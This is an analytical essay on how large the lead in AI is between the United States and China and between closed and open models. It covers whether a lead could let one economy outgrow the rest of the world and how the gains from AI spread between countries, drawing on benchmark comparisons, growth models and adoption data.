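Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion that spring, describing the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford put the gap at 2.7%. The two conclusions can both be accurate, because a model can score only a few percent lower on common tests and still be eight months behind on a broader or harder set.

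The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to how quickly capability spreads, since anyone can download an open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

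| Comparison | Gap in time | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023, Epoch AI | 7 months on average | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026, CAISI | About 8 months | 800 against 1,260 |
| Open and closed models from January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months on average | 8 points |
| Open and closed models, September 2026, Mozilla | 4.4 months | Tasks 1.74 times as long |
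| Open and closed models, 3 December 2026, Raschka | 93 days | 337 against 368 |

Small changes in these figures don't mean much. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, only because time had passed. The figures also depend on how the lag is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores jump from one model release to the next, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the follower's score. Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high. If closed models had improved smoothly, they would have passed the follower's score before that release, so this method tends to make the lag look short.

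The lags between open and closed models show no clear trend. Epoch AI earlier put the average gap at three months and seven points, slightly less than its later estimate. In hacking, the gap seems to have narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate near the top of the July 2026 range.

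If progress has accelerated, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in capability. Current evidence fits this possibility better than a rapidly closing gap, but the measurements are too noisy to be sure.

### The gap in computing power

The American advantage in chips is much larger than a lag of a few months suggests. Parrack estimates it at about nine to one between the two countries and 3.5 to one between their leading laboratories. The lag is short partly because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. At the rates in the Meek Models paper, a laboratory with a fixed budget would need about 11 months to make up a 3.5-fold disadvantage in computing power, and about 19 months to make up a ninefold one. With the faster software progress that RAND assumed, those times would fall to about nine and 15 months.

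Most of the measured lags are shorter than this. Chinese companies have been increasing their budgets and benefit from distillation and open models. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kaplan's remark about Claude suggests that such estimates may be too high.

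The chip advantage should also make American research faster. Parrack estimates that it would move at 1.9 times its rival's pace. If nothing leaked, a laboratory six months ahead would then be about 17 months ahead a year later, measured by the time its rival would need to cover the same ground. The American lead hasn't grown nearly this fast, which suggests that copying has offset most of the difference in pace so far. If the United States kept its methods and best models secret, the same chip advantage could make its lead grow much faster.

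### What public tests miss

Public comparisons can understate a lead because they leave out models that companies haven't released. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The releases are four months apart, but the American laboratory's actual lead is seven months. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

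Tests can also understate a lead when both models are near the maximum score. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 got 100%. Even a much better model could not have scored higher.

On the other hand, a lead on narrow tests can look more general than it is. CAISI's average for V4 Pro includes mathematics, where it was nearly equal, and other areas where it was much weaker. For example, it scored 44% against 78% on a private test of translating code between programming languages. A company that wants help with mathematics would therefore find V4 Pro much less than eight months behind. V4 Pro was also cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

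In hacking, the size of a measured lead can depend heavily on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The first test suggests that Kimi K3 lacks an ability the American models have, while the second suggests that it has a similar ability to theirs but is less reliable.

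Its successor then improved quickly. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had a better model by then, so the result shows that Moonshot had reached the public frontier of five months earlier.

The gap in private models matters most if AI is taking over AI research, because a laboratory can use a new model for research long before selling it. In the example of the model finished in January, the laboratory could use it to develop the next model for three months before any rival could begin to distil it. That is a modest head start at today's pace. If research became ten times as fast, the laboratory would make as much progress in those three months as it now makes in two and a half years, and public tests would not reflect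 any of it until the laboratory released a model.

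## Whether better AI makes an economy pull away

Better AI would probably make a country richer, but its economy would pull away only if it kept growing faster than other economies. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that this could happen after AGI arrives, and that the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative. Many economists doubt that growth could speed up so much, because an economy also needs work that AI does not speed up.

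### How growth could feed on itself

In recent history, economies have grown by a roughly constant percentage each year. Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew by 2% a year, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could let a country turn its output into workers. A richer country can already build more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. Once AI and robots can do the work, the country can use extra output to build more of them, which increases output further.

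This loop alone would make growth fast but steady, since twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce about twice as much. The growth rate rises because some of the new workers do research, which makes the rest more productive. Suppose a country doubles its workers and machines in ten years while research makes them all 50% more productive. Its output triples, but the next doubling requires only twice as many new workers and machines as the first, so it takes less than seven years. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called *superexponential*.

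Davidson illustrates it with an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size. If output is *Y* and the growth rate is *kY*, output rises by *kY*² a year, which means that 1/*Y* falls by *k* every year. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ therefore reaches, after *t* years,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

The table shows two economies that start at 1.2 and 1, with *k* at 0.02.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
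|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

In this example, growth rates rise smoothly in both economies, from 2.4% to 60% a year for the leader and from 2% to 10% for the follower. The follower stays on the same path as the leader, a little over eight years behind, but that delay produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. If the leader started only 1% ahead, its lead would grow to only 5% by year 40, but by year 49 it would have twice the follower's output.

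The leader's output becomes infinite before year 42, so the formula can describe growth only for a limited time. One country can dominate only if growth becomes very fast. In another of Davidson's examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies eventually double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

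In the formula, the advantage also comes from having a larger economy rather than better AI. China would pull away from Canada even if they had identical AI. A capability lead helps only if it first makes the leader's economy larger or lets this kind of growth start sooner.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries trade, so each one's growth depends partly on the others. Davidson therefore applies the argument to trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc that produces the remaining 75% and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

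This requirement resembles a gap threshold, except it concerns the size of the economy rather than the quality of its AI. A leader just above the threshold pulls away slowly at first. Under Davidson's formula, a bloc that started with 51% of world output and a growth rate of 3% a year would have 58% of output after 30 years, but about 84% three years later.

Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. If US output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, as he estimates Britain's share did over four centuries, that share would be about 73%. The same rise would take China from 20% to 67%. Both figures depend on an enormous gain that rivals don't share, although the United States would need only a threefold gain to reach half.

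A bloc could produce more than half of world output without any gain from better AI. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5%, though they would lose this majority if Britain stayed out.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in many countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. It might never have to stop trading, because threatening to stop could be enough to get it better terms.

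This reply works if trade matters equally to both sides, but it can fail if the leader depends on trade more. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and losing trade cuts the leader's output to a quarter of its former level and the rest of the world's to half. The leader then produces 15 and the rest of the world 20, so the leader no longer produces most of the world's output. A country that leads in AI software but imports its machinery could easily be in this position.

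### Copying, breakaway groups and space

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that others would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies. By default, he expects trade to move much of the new production abroad. He thinks the most likely exception is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

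Outgrowing the rest of the world would also set a dangerous precedent within the group that did it. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. Davidson doubts that this problem would stop a single country, because its government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away, or a bloc held together by a shared ideology such as democracy. It seems more serious for a loose alliance, whose smaller members would have good reason to worry about a second split.

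A country might also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If each country claimed the rest in proportion to its output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the energy, and the balance between countries would not change. If the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, a moderate economic lead could become overwhelming. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

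A temporary lead could become permanent even if countries claim resources only in proportion to their output. If a country that produces 90% of world output claims 90% of the sun's energy, its rivals will have only 10% between them, even if they later match its technology.

### How quickly factories could multiply

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would hardly slow a leader down. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers would still need months to take its products apart and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

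Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if other countries had similarly good AI, but he expected them to be at least some months behind the leader.

They then disagreed about what the leader could build in that time. Davidson expected the burst of progress in AI software to end eventually, and other countries to then get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the world's useful factories, machines and robots before its rivals caught up.

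That would require extremely fast construction. A country with 5% of the world's physical capital would have to multiply it 19-fold to match the rest of the world, even if no other country built anything. To do so in six months, it would have to double its capital about every six weeks. Davidson estimated that capital would double in about a year just after AGI, and at that rate the country's share would rise to only about 7% in six months. A country that started with a quarter of the world's capital would need to double it about every four months.

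A company would find it even harder to pull away. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to match that in time. If it doubled once a year, matching the rest of the world would take nearly nine years. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because a company might start building in earnest with AI much better than the first AGI.

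### The work that AI does not speed up

All of these growth rates are for an economy in which AI and robots can do essentially all the work. If some necessary work still depends on people, that work limits how fast the whole economy can grow, just as slow clinical trials limit how quickly AI can bring new drugs to patients.

Economists describe such limits with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At zero, an economy needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, enough of either can replace the other. Suppose AI makes half of an economy's work *A* times as productive and leaves the other half unchanged. With σ for the elasticity and output starting at 1,

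output = (½ *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2*A*/(1 + *A*). AI that is ten times better raises output to 1.82, AI that is 100 times better raises it to 1.98, and no improvement in AI can raise it above 2.

A lead in AI then brings a much less than proportionate lead in output. If the leader's AI makes this half of the work 100 times as productive and its rival's makes it ten times as productive, the leader's tenfold lead brings only 9% more output. If the figures are ten and nine, an 11% lead in AI brings 1% more output.

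Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and work out the most that AI could add. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output rises to

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its old level. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Elasticity | AI takes over software (2% of output) | AI takes over a third of output | AI takes over 95% of output |
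|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% more | 14% more | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times as much |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times as much | 8,000 times as much |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, partly because studies of how easily machines replace workers generally find values below one. At that value, if AI became infinitely good at cognitive work that makes up a third of output, the economy would grow by less than a fifth.

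Computers provide some support for a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's point that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, but are not 100 million times as productive. The share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computers got better.

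### Better machines or more automated tasks

The history of automation suggests that productivity growth depends more on how many tasks machines can do than on how well they do them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines for already automated tasks kept improving, about 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared. This figure relies partly on ChatGPT's estimates of when businesses automated each task, and the method gives much weaker results if automation was only half as fast as those estimates imply.

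A country whose AI is far better at writing code may gain less than one whose AI is only adequate at code, paperwork and warehouse work. Companies measure the AI race mainly with test scores, so this distinction is easy to miss.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth explodes only after the last of these weak links disappears. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains can come only once AI can do the vast majority of these tasks.

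Weak links may make AI more useful for causing damage than for creating wealth. Jones notes that breaking one link can be very damaging, so AI that is superhuman at software could do great harm by hacking a financial system long before it makes anyone much richer. A country's lead in AI might therefore weaken its rivals more than it enriches the country itself.

### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

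Critics of the weak-links model reply that companies would direct their efforts at whatever limits their output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice a bottleneck creates a strong incentive to remove it. In the example with two equal halves, making AI 1,000 times better instead of 100 times raises output only from 1.98 to 2.00, while doubling productivity in the slow half raises it from 1.98 to 3.92.

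Coey also suggests counting AI as a new kind of worker, whose numbers grow with investment. Robots could extend this to physical work, and if they can repair wiring and care for patients, slow-growing human labour would no longer limit growth. The model is calibrated on decades of data from when no machine could replace a worker so completely, so it may not be a good guide to AGI.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

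Some work may still be hard to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the last weak link, and that people will hold back growth even if they do only 1% of the work. But that limit could still be high. Automating the other 99% could make output 100 times as large if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, though it would make output less than five times as large if the elasticity is 0.25.

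AI research also has bottlenecks beyond the tasks that still need humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that for progress to keep accelerating, AI must both become smarter and need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can support a growing number of automated researchers.

Bottlenecks can make a small lead in automation bring little advantage at first and a large one later. At an elasticity of 0.5, a country that has automated 98% of its work can produce up to 50 times as much as before, while one that has automated 99% can produce up to 100 times as much. That lead of one percentage point doubles the maximum output, whereas a lead of 11% to 10% raises it by only about 1%. Even if automation is gradual, the country that automates the last few tasks first could get far ahead until its rivals do the same.

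### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 of them. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years and to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Goldman Sachs estimates about 1.5 points. Korinek and Suh project growth of about 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years, and an Epoch AI model gives 30%, although its lead author expects such growth to take longer.

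The table shows what these forecasts would mean for a leading country if it got the whole gain for ten years while an otherwise identical country got none and grew by 2% a year. It treats the last two forecasts as extra growth, as Cunningham does.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Leader's advantage after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 16% |
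| Korinek and Suh | 18 points | 5 times as rich |
| Epoch AI model | 30 points | 13 times as rich |

Under Acemoglu's forecast, even a country totally excluded from AI would lose little. That forecast dates from 2024, though, and the progress of AI agents since then suggests that its figure of 4.6% of tasks is too low. Under the high forecasts, exclusion would be disastrous, but a rival a few months behind would still get nearly the same AI.

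### How much extra code becomes extra software

Software developers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their work is a good place to look for bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a finished program:

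| What they measured | Developers with AI tools, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still had to review the code and decide when a program was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

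The study also compares several generations of tools, which gives a rough idea of what better AI is worth. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that write and edit code alongside the developer raised commits by about another 70% and releases by another 20%. A firm with the newer tools would therefore have a real advantage over one with only the older ones, but a much smaller one than the increase in commits suggests.

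In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where AI may be more valuable.

These bottlenecks may also ease. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect ways of working that predate AI. Companies could use smaller teams and move people from writing code to testing and releasing it. If AI learns to review code reliably, a much larger share of the 180% could reach users.

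### When a slightly better model wins the customer

A small lead can bring large rewards in a single market even if it does little for the whole economy. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why "superstars" earn so much more than people who are nearly as talented. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding performance, so listeners prefer the best singer, and recordings let that singer reach all of them. AI models only partly fit this description, because a company can copy its best model almost for free but needs chips to run each copy.

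Buyers may also pay far more for a slightly better model because mistakes are expensive. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on practical web programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) at a total cost of $75, or about $1.20 a run. If a hypothetical rival succeeded 80% of the time at ten cents a run, and each failure cost $100 to fix, 100 tasks would cost $2,010 with the rival ($10 for runs and $2,000 for repairs) and about $920 with Fable 5.1 ($120 for runs and $800 for repairs). The buyer would still save money with Fable 5.1 if it cost $10 a run, 100 times the rival's price.

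Close competition removes most of that pricing power. If another model succeeded 90% of the time at $1 a run, using it would cost the buyer $1,100 in total, and the buyer would switch to it if Anthropic charged more than $3 a run for Fable 5.1. Actual prices also don't always rise with quality. In the same test, Fable 5.1 matched the accuracy of Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 and cost less.

Clients usually won't pay for a job that is only nearly finished. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. It includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges count a project as a success only if the result is at least as good as a paid professional's.

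The best models score far higher than close rivals on this measure. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company with the better model could complete about twice as many of these projects without human help.

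But that advantage may not last long. The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects when the index began in October 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's 21% was already higher than Fable 5's leading score from a few months earlier.

High scores on other tests do not guarantee that a model can complete freelance projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model got 98% on the hardest level of a difficult mathematics test and 100% on a test of hacking skills, yet completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. Even a perfect score on such projects would not mean AI could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much professional work involves finding out what the client needs.

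Leads look much smaller on another test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, a difference of three tasks. On this evidence, a customer would have little reason to pay much more for the top model.

Winning a market can transform a company without changing the balance between countries. American output is about $25 trillion a year on Davidson's figures, so an American AI company that won an extra $100 billion a year in sales from foreign rivals would directly add at most 0.4% to it. Sales won from another American company might add nothing.

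## How the gains from AI spread between countries

A lead in AI strengthens a country against its rivals only if they gain less from AI than it does. If the gains spread widely, the leader becomes richer but gets little advantage over its rivals.

The benefits of AI reach a country in four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| What spreads | What a country needs to get it |
|---|---|
| Access to models | Electricity, an internet connection and a supplier willing to sell |
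| Use at work | Skilled staff, and tasks that AI can do |
| Productivity gains | Reorganised firms, good data and, for physical work, machines |
| Ownership of the profits | Shares in the companies that sell AI, or that earn more by using it |

A country can get access to AI years before it gets the other benefits. A shopkeeper in Benin and a lawyer in New York may use the same chatbot, but it will probably save the lawyer more time. Output can also rise in one country while the profits go to another. If Americans own a factory in Brazil, better AI may increase Brazil's output but mostly enrich the owners.

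### Why the leader would sell its AI abroad

Davidson expects the gains to spread mainly because of trade. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines that the United States develops AGI first and can use it to do a vast amount of thinking. But building a car also takes workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore have a lot to gain by selling to foreign firms.

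In his example, American AI teaches workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better ones, such as robots. Those robots then help build the next generation there. Industry stays spread around the world because each generation of machines is built where the previous one is.

How widely the gains spread could have a large effect on national power. If AI tripled output in the United States and nowhere else, the American share of world output would rise from a quarter to half. If American companies sold the same AI to everyone and output tripled everywhere, the American share would stay at a quarter, although Americans would earn money from the sales.

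The argument is strongest while factories are scarce and slow to build. If robots could build new factories in the United States within months, as Kokotajlo expects, American companies would need German ones less.

### Who keeps the extra money

Competition between AI companies determines how much of the gain foreign customers keep. Suppose an American AI lets a German factory earn an extra €50 million a year and costs €5 million a year to run. If only one company sells such an AI, it can charge nearly €50 million and profit by about €45 million. If two companies sell equally good AI, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to €5 million, and the factory keeps about €45 million.

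Now suppose one company's AI is slightly better. It adds €50 million, while its rival's adds €45 million, and each costs €5 million to run. The rival can cut its price to €5 million, leaving the factory with €40 million. The better company can therefore charge at most €10 million, for a profit of €5 million. This profit equals the difference in value between the two products, so the return to the lead is proportional.

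The American government could raise that return by making its companies act as one seller. If no foreign company offered anything similar, the American companies could together take almost all of the €45 million. Davidson warns that a complete ban on foreign sales would greatly reduce the companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

American companies might also use their profits to buy factories abroad. Davidson leaves open whether they could eventually own most of the world's physical capital, which would concentrate income in the United States even if production stayed elsewhere. But Germany could still tax a factory on its territory or block its sale, and in a war it could seize it, so the location of industry would matter as well as its ownership.

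Some of the profits from AI already go to countries without leading models. *AI's Economic Winners*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, gives examples including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Japan, which produces about 90% of two types of material needed to make them. When American companies build more data centres, these suppliers earn more.

### Who uses AI now

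The best available data on AI use come from companies that sell it. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest release. Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

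| Period | North | South | Gap | North relative to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 times |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. But in the latest quarter the number of users grew by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, so the South caught up very slightly in relative terms, though a change that small could easily be noise.

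The United States builds the best models but ranks only 21st in AI use, at 33.0%. The figure is 64.3% in Singapore and above 70% in the United Arab Emirates. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that both countries have invested heavily in fast internet and digital skills. Use can also rise quickly in a country that isn't at the frontier. South Korea's rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in one quarter.

These figures are a poor measure of how much people get out of AI, since someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. They are also estimates. According to the Digital Tourism Think Tank, Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products and adjusts it for each country's devices, internet access and population. The adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft's software. Microsoft also sells AI and cloud services, so it benefits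 if governments see low use as a problem to solve.

Anthropic's data measure how much each country uses AI, but cover only its own model, Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per working-age person as India and 23 times as much as Nigeria.

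Use of Claude has since become slightly more concentrated. The top 20 countries accounted for 48% of the sum of all countries' per-person use in February 2026, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026). The order at the top changes quickly, though. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia had taken first place by the summer, with more than six times the use its population would suggest.

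Anthropic has an interest in showing that Claude matters to the economy, and its figures leave out China, where it doesn't sell Claude. Programmers also use Claude heavily, which raises the scores of countries with many software companies. Even so, a 17-fold gap in the amount of use is much larger than the gaps in Microsoft's count of users, which fits the idea that basic access spreads faster than heavy use.

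Even rich countries have barely started to use AI deeply, so the country that eventually benefits most could be one that ranks low today. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 and found that only 7% used AI significantly, while 27% didn't use it at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, reports that about 45% of US businesses paid for AI, but that in a different survey only about 10% said they used it to produce goods and services.

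Production of AI is far more concentrated than its use. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, but it puts the American share of visits to ChatGPT at only 19%. The computing figure is rough because the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. According to the World Bank, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produce 87% of notable AI models and receive 91% of venture capital for AI. Most people who use AI therefore use systems that foreign companies built and own.

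### Forecasts of unequal gains

The Council of Economic Advisers compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which caused a "Great Divergence" as industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It asks whether AI will cause a second one, but doesn't estimate how large the gap between countries could become. The forecasts it lists of how much AI will add to output range from about 1% to more than 45%. Nearly all of them are for the United States or the world as a whole, so they can't show whether other countries will keep up.

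The council works for the president, and its report promotes his policies. For example, it notes that the economies of the members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown at 2.5% a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. The comparison is weak evidence that joining helps, because the growth came before the partnership existed.

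One forecast on the council's list, by Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), does deal with divergence. It estimates that AI could raise American output by 4.7% to 19.5% in the long run. The high figure applies if AI and robots mainly replace unskilled workers. Poor countries then lose much of the advantage of cheap labour, and investors move their money to rich countries, where machines replace expensive workers. Part of the American gain therefore comes from investment that poor countries lose.

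IMF research from 2025 suggested that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. How much this would widen the income gap depends on how large the gains are. The ratio between rich and poor countries' incomes would rise by only about 4% if rich countries gained 8% and poor ones 4%, but by 80% if they gained 800% and 400%.

Even in the IMF's scenario of high AI adoption, AI adds only about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has warned that AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Both organisations advise governments on development, and the UNDP runs its own programmes, so they have some reason to emphasise gaps that better policy could close.

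No one can yet check these forecasts against results. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that generative AI had hardly begun to affect American productivity. If the gains are not yet visible in the leading country, it is too early to measure how unequally they have spread.

### How late technologies arrive and how deeply countries use them

Earlier technologies offer a better guide. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They separated how long a technology took to reach a country from how intensively the country then used it.

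New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. But the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. A country may get its first computers within a few years and still have few per worker decades later.

Small differences in growth can produce large gaps in income if they last long enough. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali, and today it is about 25 times as high. The 1800 figure is rough because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. British income per person had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's for the ratio to increase fivefold. Slow adoption of technology explains only part of this, because colonial rule, conflict and weak institutions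 also held Mali back.

### Whether AI shortens the delays

AI has nearly eliminated the first delay for people with a good internet connection, who can often use a new model on the day it comes out. But according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI. Their delay depends on how quickly they get electricity, computers and internet access, and a better model does little to speed that up. Language is another obstacle. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that AI handles poorly, use is low even after accounting for income and internet access.

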